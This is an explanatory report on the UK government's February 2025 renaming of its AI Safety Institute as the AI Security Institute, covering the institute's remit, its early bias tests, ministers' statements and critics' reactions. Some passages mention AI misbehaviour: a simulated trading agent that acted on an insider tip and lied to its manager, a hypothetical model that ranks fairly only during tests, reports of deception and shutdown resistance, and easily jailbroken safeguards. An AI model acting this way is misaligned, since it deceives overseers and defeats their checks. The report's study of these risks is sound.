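# The renaming of the UK AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025

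## The institute before the change, and what "safety" and "security" mean

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and linked the new name to risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Ministers said the work would stay the same, but critics said the government was abandoning a broad idea of safety. To judge whether the new name changed the work, readers need to know what the institute did before and what people meant by "safety" and "security".

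### A testing body without powers

The institute (AISI under either name) is a research organisation inside the British government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of 28 countries at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch made permanent the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had begun earlier in 2023 with £100 million to study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

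*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in the month of the launch, is the fullest account of what the government wanted. DSIT, which housed the institute until July 2026, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The AI Security Institute now describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

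The AI Safety Institute (2024) described several forms of testing in a paper on its approach to evaluations. Staff run large sets of questions through a model automatically to get a first, rather shallow reading of what it can do. Experts then try to break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. In "human uplift" studies, researchers compare what people can achieve with the model to what they can achieve with existing tools such as a search engine. Staff also test how far AI agents can get by themselves. These are systems that carry out plans over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

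Much of this happens before the public can use a model. Nine leading companies agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), reported in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that the first pre-release tests were under way by 5 February 2024. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a model from Anthropic before release. The AI Security Institute lists both tests among its publications.

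The institute is not a regulator. DSIT's founding paper said that it would not determine regulation, be responsible for decisions to release a model, or certify any system as safe. Companies share their models voluntarily, and the weakness of that arrangement showed early. *Safety first?* (2024), a paper from the independent Ada Lovelace Institute, cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it requested. When developers did give access, the paper said, AISI could usually only prompt the model and could not see its training data. The paper called for new laws that would let AISI compel access and block dangerous releases.

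No such law has followed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use; Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces the exchange. Sixteen months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the British framework. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House had asked American companies that autumn to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies finished their own reviews, and that access was restored after 17 days. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, again rejected compulsory testing. He argued that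 rules imposed by Britain alone could restrict access to technology from overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

The institute had no powers to lose in the renaming. The renaming could still change what the staff study, and any such change can be judged by comparing their work with the institute's founding scope.

### The scope in 2023 and 2024

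In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak said the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Officials kept this broad scope in the founding paper, where they set out four areas for early tests.

Testers of "dual-use capabilities" would measure how much a model could help someone who wanted to cause harm through cyber-crime, chemical and biological science or disinformation. Tests of "societal impacts" would cover psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Testers would also assess how easily a determined user could get round a model's safeguards. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, they would look for abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-replicating and adapting to human attempts to intervene.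 Officials also suggested a possible research project on techniques for finding bias in training data.

*Oral evidence* (2023) records a hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, six days after the launch, at which MPs checked whether the government meant the wide version of "safety". Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, to define the word. Clifford said it covered what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and also how far a system's actions match its user's intentions. Bias doesn't obviously fit either part of this definition, since an employer's tool that repeats the employer's prejudices is doing what its user intends. Yet Clifford said that the summit had covered bias and discrimination as dimensions of safety, and when Clark pressed him, he agreed that unacceptable bias in an AI system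 is a safety risk. His answer is good evidence of how the government used the word in 2023. It is weaker evidence of what the institute's staff were going to do, because he did not run the institute and was two days from the end of his appointment.

Within three months the description had shrunk, and it no longer included the words "bias" and "discrimination". In February 2024 Hogarth listed four strands of work: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The misuse strand now concentrated on chemical and biological capabilities and on cyber-attacks. Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist from Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts, which Hogarth described as measuring how contact with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use the systems for.

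### The early tests for bias

The AI Safety Institute nevertheless worked on bias, at least for a while. Its evaluations paper, published four days after Hogarth's report, included two studies of it.

For one of them, staff repeated a 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues on image generators. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models, both open and closed, and took the first 12 images from each. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

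The institute designed the career study itself. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. They set up a language model as the user's "friend", as some existing apps do, and had it recommend a career. One profile described a teenager who liked French and history. If the parents were affluent, the model suggested diplomat in 93% of its answers and historian in 4%. If they were less affluent, it suggested diplomat in only 13% and historian in 74%. Staff chose careers because jobs pay different salaries, which makes the harm concrete. Earlier bias benchmarks were mostly not designed to capture concrete harm.

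This is weak as a measurement. The institute did not name the model or say how many profiles it used, and it published percentages for only one pair. It varied sex as well as class but published no figures for sex. The work also came from demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, which the institute cautioned were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, not to present robust research. Still, the institute did more than state an aim. It designed a new test for bias, ran it, and found a large effect.

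Bias was one of three case studies in the paper. The others covered misuse and autonomous systems. They included a simulation by the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which an AI trading agent under pressure acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it to its manager. For the societal strand, the institute planned to build on the bias work with studies of psychological and "epistemic" effects, the latter meaning effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it.

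When the institute published its first technical results on frontier models in May 2024, the tests covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. This does not prove that staff had stopped working on bias, because it was only one exercise and the institute had always said it would publish only part of what it found. But the published programme had already moved away from this work nine months before the renaming, which weakens the case that the new name caused its loss.

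### Four terms and one model

Part of the dispute over the name is about which risks "AI safety" covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted before the Bletchley summit that AI safety "is not an established term".

The institute's scope included both AI safety and AI security from the start. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and be of any type, including social and economic. In the same list of definitions, the department defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage, steal or leak them.

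Many computer scientists distinguish safety from security by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) reserve "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for defending against people who act on purpose. They use the example of a message sent over a noisy line to show why the two need different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption. But an attacker can change the message and recompute the checksum, so protecting against deliberate tampering requires cryptography.

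Since February 2025, the government has used "AI security" to mean protecting people and the state from serious AI risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. This usage fits neither scheme because it classifies harms by their severity and type.

The other two terms refer to particular dangers. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer oversee or correct an advanced AI system.

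Suppose an employer uses an AI model to rank job applicants, and it marks down qualified people because of their parents' occupations. A fraudster uses the same model to write letters that appear to come from a bank, which is misuse. The developer then retrains the model to remove the bias, but it ranks applicants fairly during tests and unfairly afterwards, which is an early warning of loss of control.

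| Whose meaning | Biased hiring advice | Help for a fraudster | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety", DSIT in 2023 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Security", DSIT in 2023 | Not covered | Only if the fraudster attacks the model itself | Not covered |
| "Safety", Lin and colleagues | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| "Security", Lin and colleagues | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
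| "Security", government since 2025 | Not covered | Covered | Unclear from the word alone |

Under the government's 2023 definitions, "safety" covered all three cases, while "security" covered none of them outright. The institute could continue the same work under its new name only if "security" took on a broader meaning than it had in the founding paper.

The fraudster is the hardest case to classify. Lin and colleagues count deliberate exploitation as a security matter, but their formal definition of security concerns attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations. A fraudster who simply asks for a convincing letter and gets one has not attacked the system. If the model refuses and the fraudster tricks it into complying, that is an attack on the system as well as a fraud on the victim. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because when the institute and the company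 Faculty AI tried basic prompting tricks for the 2024 evaluations paper, they bypassed the safeguards immediately.

Bias, such as an unfair ranking of job applicants, fits none of the three meanings of security. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit a predictable bias, for instance to target disinformation, but the security problem there is the attacker. Keeping the word "safety" would not have guaranteed that the institute studied bias either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the 2025 edition had addressed. AISI staff serve in that report's secretariat.

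Sources disagree about how severe resistance to correction must be before the term "loss of control" applies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no common, clear definition, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes two of the candidate definitions. The first, from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the code names resistance to goal modification as one possible source of the risk. The second, from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, is stricter and requires systems to be operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 edition, whose wording *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts,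 requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The model in the example would concern a European assessor, but it falls well short of the other two definitions because its developer can still switch it off.

The institute still treats the subject as part of its remit, although the word "security" might suggest otherwise. It lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. At the end of November 2026, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

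## What ministers said in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the new name four times in ten days. On 14 February his department issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and he announced the change in a speech to security officials and politicians, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee that scrutinised the department, and made a written statement to Parliament.

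The four texts share whole sentences, so they are not independent accounts. Where the wording differs, Kyle may have changed his message, or different officials may have drafted the texts.

Announcements like these are good evidence of what a minister intended and whom he was trying to persuade, but poor evidence of what staff did afterwards. On 24 February, for example, Kyle told Onwurah that he had launched the criminal misuse team, but told Parliament that the institute would launch it. The two documents he signed that day are inconsistent about whether the team already existed, so they can't establish how the institute spent the following year.

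### What Kyle announced

Along with the new name, Kyle announced a team to research AI-enabled crime jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, to assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that could serve both ordinary research and weapons. Its work on cyber-attacks would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority in that field.

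It is hard to tell how much of the security work was new. On 14 February Kyle described the partnership with Dstl in the future tense, but in his letter ten days later he described close collaboration as already happening. The institute had already said in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, the May 2024 post reporting its first technical results, that it was working with government national security experts on its cyber tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, spoke in the press release of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community, which fits this record better than calling the work new would.

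In Munich, Kyle said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download and run an open model, while the developer of a closed one controls access to it. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, but said Britain had to scrutinise models from every jurisdiction. He did not name China in that passage, though earlier in the speech he had used the Chinese developer DeepSeek as his example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. He said the government would share the test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

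Kyle repeated the instruction in the letter and the written statement, but the press release omitted it. The institute could enforce the instruction only for open models, which it can download without permission. It still depends on developers' goodwill for early access to closed models.

The institute tested open models and eventually published more than Kyle had promised. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading closed models. The open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute called this its first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models. It also disclosed an earlier internal comparison, which it had kept private much as Kyle had said it would, showing a gap of six to ten months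 for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute published another assessment that month, this time with its American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

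These tests are consistent with Kyle's instruction but do not prove that it caused them. The institute had used open models before, including in its 2024 study of stereotypes in image generators.

Of the four texts, only the press release mentioned an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed it the day before. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI tools could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to collaborate on scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. The government would also draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses data on Claude usage to study AI's effects on the economy.

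The memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding, and leaves future procurement decisions open. In the press release, the government said it would seek similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

Under one clause, the institute would continue its research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. In the same memorandum, the department agreed to explore using Anthropic's products and to keep studying their dangers. This is a potential conflict of interest, and the memorandum contains no provision for managing it. The department had dealt with the chair's personal interests. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that Hogarth gave up his Anthropic shares, at a price fixed as of June 2023, when he took up the role, so that he would not profit from later events. But such rules do not address the department's own interest in a supplier's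 success.

The agreement led to further work. In January 2026 the department selected Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for jobseekers on GOV.UK, the government's website, which the company described as building on the memorandum. The Government Digital Service (2026) reported that by March the latest version of GOV.UK Chat, a separate product, was also running on Claude. None of this shows that the institute treated Anthropic's models more leniently than other companies' models.

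The memorandum also helps to date the decision on the name, because Kyle and Amodei signed it on 13 February and it already refers to the "AI Security Institute". The department's register dates Hogarth's new title from 10 February, but this is weaker evidence. Officials updated the register on 24 February and may have applied the new name to a term of office that began on the 10th.

### Whether the work would change

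The four texts differ most on whether the institute was changing course.

| Subject | Press release, 14 February | Munich speech, 14 February | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | Written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and freedom of speech | The institute "will not focus on" them | Staff are "not looking into" free speech or "deciding what counts as" bias | The institute "will not focus on" such issues | The work "doesn't centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias |
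| Change or continuity | A "reset", but the work "won't change" | The change matches what most people would expect | The change matches public expectations | The name reflects priorities the team has "always" had |
| Loss of control | Absent | "Catastrophic" | Risks may come from "the models themselves" | Risks may come from "the models themselves" |
| Testing models from any country | Absent | Included, with results for allies but not the public | Included | Included, with research shared with allies |
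| Anthropic agreement | Included | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The clearest contradiction is in the press release. Officials announced a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute, whose focus would be "clearer than ever" and would not include bias or freedom of speech. A few paragraphs later, they quoted Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change" and, in the same sentence, promising a "renewed focus".

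The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted Kyle's assurance with the government's statement on bias and reported, in the newspaper's own words, that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias. The government had written only that the institute "will not" focus on bias, which leaves open whether it was doing so at the time.

There are two ways to reconcile Kyle's assurance with the rest of the press release. He may have meant that staff had already stopped working on bias, so ruling it out changed nothing. Or he may have meant that the main programme of tests, on weapons and cyber-attacks, would continue while a smaller activity ended.

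The speech fits the first reading better, because Kyle used the present tense to tell his audience what the institute's scientists were not doing. The results the institute posted in May 2024 give him some support, since they covered no tests for bias. But in the same post the institute wrote that it was important to study AI's direct impact on users and that it had research under way. Staff were therefore still working on at least part of the societal strand nine months before the renaming. Neither reading can be confirmed, because Kyle gave no list of projects, staff numbers or budget in any of the four texts.

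Hogarth also stressed continuity. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security," he said in the press release, adding that its scientists evaluated "serious risks to the public". He had led the organisation since it was a taskforce and knew its work far better than Kyle did. But a year earlier, he had listed societal impacts as one of its four strands of work. His statement is defensible as a description of where most of the effort went, but it could mislead readers into thinking the institute had only ever studied security. A chair is also unlikely to contradict the minister in a government press release.

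Kyle put more weight on continuity in his written statement to Parliament on 24 February. The press release had said that national security and protection from crime "will become" founding principles of Britain's approach to AI "from today". Kyle's statement said that they "will continue to be" a driving principle. In the meantime, news reports had pointed out the apparent contradiction, which may explain the new wording, though Kyle did not say so.

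His letter of the same day complicates that explanation, because in it he kept the firmer position that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". By writing "such as", he arguably ruled out more than the press release had. Kyle told both Onwurah and Parliament that other schemes in his department dealt with these matters. The committee published the letter on 12 March, according to UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

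These differences could matter to a researcher at the institute who wanted, for example, to repeat the 2024 test in which a model recommended different careers to teenagers with richer and poorer parents. Under the letter, that work could be a side project at most. The written statement leaves more room for it, since an organisation can do plenty of work that isn't central to it.

In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not be politicians. This is a reasonable objection to officials ruling on what is fair, or, in his phrase, "deciding what counts as bias", but a weaker objection to their measuring how a model treats different groups. In the careers test, staff could report that the model's advice changed with the parents' occupations and leave others to judge whether the gap was unjust. Kyle could reply that measuring and judging can't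 be fully separated, because someone has to choose which groups to compare and which differences to publish, but he did not make that argument.

The written statement also overstates how constant the institute's priorities had been. Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyber-attacks had been priorities from the beginning, but the founding plan also included bias, which the government later dropped.

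### Loss of control

In the press release, the government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of "serious AI risks". In each case, a person uses AI to do harm. The press release did not mention loss of control over AI.

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote for Fortune that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". The article first appeared at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on 13 February, one minute past midnight in London, before Kyle spoke in Munich. Meyer's inference was fair given what the government had released by then.

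In his speech, Kyle named three subjects the institute's scientists were working on: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and how AI could undermine human control. Later he said that losing oversight and control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He singled out artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

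Kyle was more restrained on 24 February. The letter and the written statement both cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Kyle did not use the words "catastrophic" or "control" in these passages. He told Parliament, but did not say in the letter, that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

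The institute's later work matched the speech more closely than the press release, which had left out the risk of AI evading human control. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described tracking capabilities that could help AI evade human control as one of the institute's research priorities. A minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords the same in January 2026, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

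The most likely explanation for the omission is that the press release and the speech had different audiences. The press release, written for the British public and press, linked the institute to crime prevention, economic growth and "more money in people's pockets". Familiar crimes suit that message better than machines escaping control. In Munich, Kyle was addressing people who work on catastrophic threats. He also assured AI companies there that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access". No document confirms that he tailored the texts this way, but the differences are easier to explain as choices of emphasis than as changes of policy within a single day.

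### The evidence for urgency

Kyle gave most of his evidence in Munich, some of it about crimes that had already happened. He said that attackers had used a live deepfake in a video call to steal $25 million, and that reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material had quadrupled in a year at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images.

Kyle attributed the rest of his claims to the institute's own research. He said there had been a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security, and that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. He also said that developers' safeguards were not sufficient, and that testers could get round them in every model the institute had examined. He added that capabilities were almost certain to keep improving,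 and that systems acting with little human instruction would bring new risks. He repeated only the 18-month trend in the letter and none of these findings in the written statement.

Kyle named no models and gave no test scores. The most likely published basis for two of the claims is the UK AISI post from May 2024. The institute had asked five models more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions, and several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. All the models whose safeguards it tested were "highly vulnerable" to basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

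Kyle left out the limits that the same exercise had found. The models could solve simple hacking challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those for university students, and none could carry out longer and more complex tasks alone. By February 2025 the institute had tested newer models, so those limits may already have been out of date. Kyle was careful to say only that models had reached PhD level on question sets, which is a much narrower claim than saying they could do a chemist's job or help someone build a weapon.

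Evidence from later in the year supported his claims well. UK AISI said in its December 2025 report that models had first reached its expert baseline in 2024 and now exceeded it by up to 60%. Testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but some systems took much more effort. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to extract answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

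The institute produced the test results Kyle cited while it was still called the AI Safety Institute and its remit included bias. The results are a strong argument for testing dangerous capabilities, but the institute's staff were already doing that. Kyle offered no evidence that work on bias had slowed those tests or taken resources from them.

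## How researchers, civil society and Parliament reacted

Researchers, campaigners and think tanks responded on the day Kyle announced the new name. Some thought the government had abandoned people who suffer from biased systems. Others feared that the institute would be too lenient with AI companies, or would neglect the danger of losing control of AI. One newsletter welcomed the change, predicting that an institute with a narrower focus would do more about that danger.

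None of these commentators spoke from inside the institute, and most relied on the press release that DSIT (2025) had issued that morning. The statements from the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Center for Data Innovation and the Center for AI Policy do not mention Kyle's warning, given in Munich the same Friday, that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. They are good evidence of how the announcement was received, but not of what the institute's staff did afterwards.

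Some trade journalists read more into the press release than it contained, and took it to mean that the institute's work would change, although Kyle had said that it "won't change". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said that the institute would drop its focus on "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, although officials had also listed chemical and biological weapons. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* ran the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and described an institute devoted to countering cyber threats. A week later, SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name* called the change "quite a significant step".

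### Harms without an owner

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the most detailed case against the change. He told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction on such risks could turn public opinion against AI. That would hinder Kyle's own goal of wide AI adoption, since people are unlikely to welcome systems they expect to treat them unfairly.

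Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted more of Birtwistle's statement, and the longer version is less hostile. Birtwistle called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" and accepted that every government has a duty to address national security risks. He complained that ministers had promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute and had not said who would do so now.

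Kyle (2025) answered that question ten days later in his letter to the Commons committee, naming two efforts in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports "socio-technical" remedies for bias, which deal with the people and organisations using a system as well as the software. The department also works on AI assurance, meaning ways of checking that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. So the department was nominally responsible for bias, but neither effort, as Kyle described it, involved testing the newest models before release, which is the institute's particular job.

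A better reply to Birtwistle, which Kyle did not make, is that the institute mostly tests general-purpose models from leading developers, whereas Birtwistle was worried about bias in AI "applications". If a tax office bought scoring software that treated one nationality as suspicious, it would probably never send it to the institute, whatever the institute's name. A regulator or a court would be better placed to deal with it. The reply is weaker when the bias comes from a general-purpose model, as in the career advice that the institute tested in 2024. Thousands of companies may build products on one such model, so it makes sense for someone to test the model itself once.

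Ten months after the renaming, an MP raised harms very similar to the stereotyped pictures and skewed career advice that the institute had studied in 2024. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and solicitor, spoke in a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She said that an image generator asked for a female solicitor would show a barely clothed woman in front of a library of books, and that AI models suggested lower hourly rates to female freelancers than to male ones.

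Kanishka Narayan, the minister replying, said that equality law already prevents discrimination when AI systems decide who gets a job or credit. Russell, who had specialised in equality law, answered that she knew of no British cases on the kind of bias she meant and was not sure the current framework would produce any. Narayan offered to look at any gaps she could identify.

The exchange gives Birtwistle's argument some support. A freelancer can't easily sue over a low quote if she never learns that the model would have quoted a man a higher figure. To detect the difference, someone has to put the same question to the model many times, changing only the person's sex, and the institute had shown it could run that sort of test.

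Birtwistle said the narrower focus did not match what the public wants and expects, while Kyle said the change brought the institute closer to public expectations. Neither cited a survey. In the December debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds quoted one by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72% of people said they would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. That figure doesn't show whether Birtwistle or Kyle was right, because it concerns regulation in general and the institute is not a regulator.

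Birtwistle also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm, while Kyle cited its warning that risks may come from the models themselves. Both points are in the report, but it covers many risks and can't be used to decide which of them one institute should study.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and said it would undermine Britain's ability to lead the global conversation about AI. He also warned that if the government ignored the data that companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

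The point about training data is a weak criticism of the renaming. Kyle had not mentioned training data, the institute's testers usually couldn't see it, and in 2023 officials had raised a project on it only as a possibility. Dudfield's point about Britain's standing is stronger, because in the same week the government had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI.

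### Too close to the industry, or too little use to it

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, concentrated on defence. AI companies had recently announced plans to bring their frontier models into national security work. Khlaaf warned that such models are vulnerable to cyber-attack and that an adversary could extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate these dangers, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from industry partnerships.

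She had some reason to worry about partnerships, because the government's agreement with Anthropic created a potential conflict of interest. But she read more into the institute's work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory than Kyle had announced. He said it would assess dual-use scientific capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. He did not say the institute would assess whether the armed forces can safely rely on a model. The institute also does not certify systems as safe, though a minister could still cite a reassuring test result as if it were a certificate.

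If the institute cut its ties with developers, it would also lose the early access to closed models that they give it voluntarily, unless Parliament passed a law requiring that access. Khlaaf's demand for insulation is therefore hard to meet without the statutory powers that ministers have repeatedly refused.

The government saw the matter differently. In December, Narayan praised the institute for working with AI companies to make their products safer, and said that it had tested more than 30 models. He saw cooperation as a large part of the institute's value. Cooperation lets testers get weaknesses fixed, which an outsider with no access might never manage, but it also gives them a stake in reporting that the fixes worked.

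Ayesha Bhatti, head of digital policy for the UK and EU at the Center for Data Innovation, made nearly the opposite complaint in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), arguing that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a global hub for best practice in using AI. She argued that China, France and the United States were concentrating on adoption, and that a body devoted to a narrow set of risks would matter little under either name.

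However, promoting a technology and testing it for dangers are awkward to combine. An institute responsible for spreading AI would have a reason to play down a test result that might frighten buyers, and the government already had a separate plan for adoption. Later evidence also weakens Bhatti's doubts about the institute's relevance. In *Reflections on AISI*, a farewell post from 2026, the institute's outgoing chief scientist reported that its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model had attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. The post also advertises for a successor, so a positive account was to be expected, but it names a specific piece of work that governments used.

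Bhatti also made a point that supports Kyle, though she did not mean to defend him. She said the institute's focus "has always been primarily on extreme risks" such as biological weapons and cyber threats. If so, the work Birtwistle regretted losing was a small part of the programme. That fits the institute's published tests from May 2024, which included none for bias. But "primarily" also allows for the studies of images and careers, and Bhatti thought the main news was that the institute would no longer commit to work on bias or disinformation. The government did not mention disinformation in its press release, so that part was her inference.

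### Whether a narrower focus protects safety

People whose main concern was catastrophic risk disagreed about whether to welcome the change. *The AI Security era has begun*, in the newsletter Transformer, disputed the view of readers who thought Britain was retreating from catastrophic risks and existential ones (threats to humanity's survival). It argued that the change was "a refocus" on those risks.

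The newsletter defended the change on political grounds. When the institute began in 2023, there was strong pressure to treat bias and ethics as part of "AI safety". The newsletter argued that combining these issues with catastrophic risks made it harder to act on those risks, because American Republicans could block a whole package over one part they disliked. It called bias very important but saw little chance of political progress on it in the near future. It therefore thought Britain had been sensible to keep the work on extreme dangers and call it "security". It acknowledged that the choice was not purely scientific, and said readers should see the rebranding mostly as an attempt to please Donald Trump.

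The newsletter Transformer had more evidence than most of the critics. It quoted Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, saying that the institute was concerned with more than "bad actors" and still took seriously the problem of keeping control of AGI-like systems. The press release gave no such assurance. Transformer also cited Politico's finding that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" on its website. Together, these details suggested that the institute's work on societal issues was shrinking while its work on control continued, which the newsletter's argument depended on.

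Its weak point is the assumption that the word "security" will protect research on loss of control. The word suggests an enemy, but an AI system can malfunction or resist correction without one. The American Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made this objection on the same day. It concluded from the government's examples of biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse that the institute would limit itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator". It compared concentrating on misuse to vetting the pilot and ignoring the condition of the aircraft. The group said that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that people were likely to hand them more and more decisions. A malfunction in a power grid, a financial market or on a battlefield could be devastating.

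The group was wrong about what the government had decided, though its analogy is a good one. Kyle had told his audience in Munich that the institute was studying how AI could undermine human control. In October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, included "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's research topics in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. Two months later, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan wrote that possible loss of control over advanced systems "warrants close attention", and that the institute's role was to build evidence on it. The outgoing chief scientist also described continuing research on control and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

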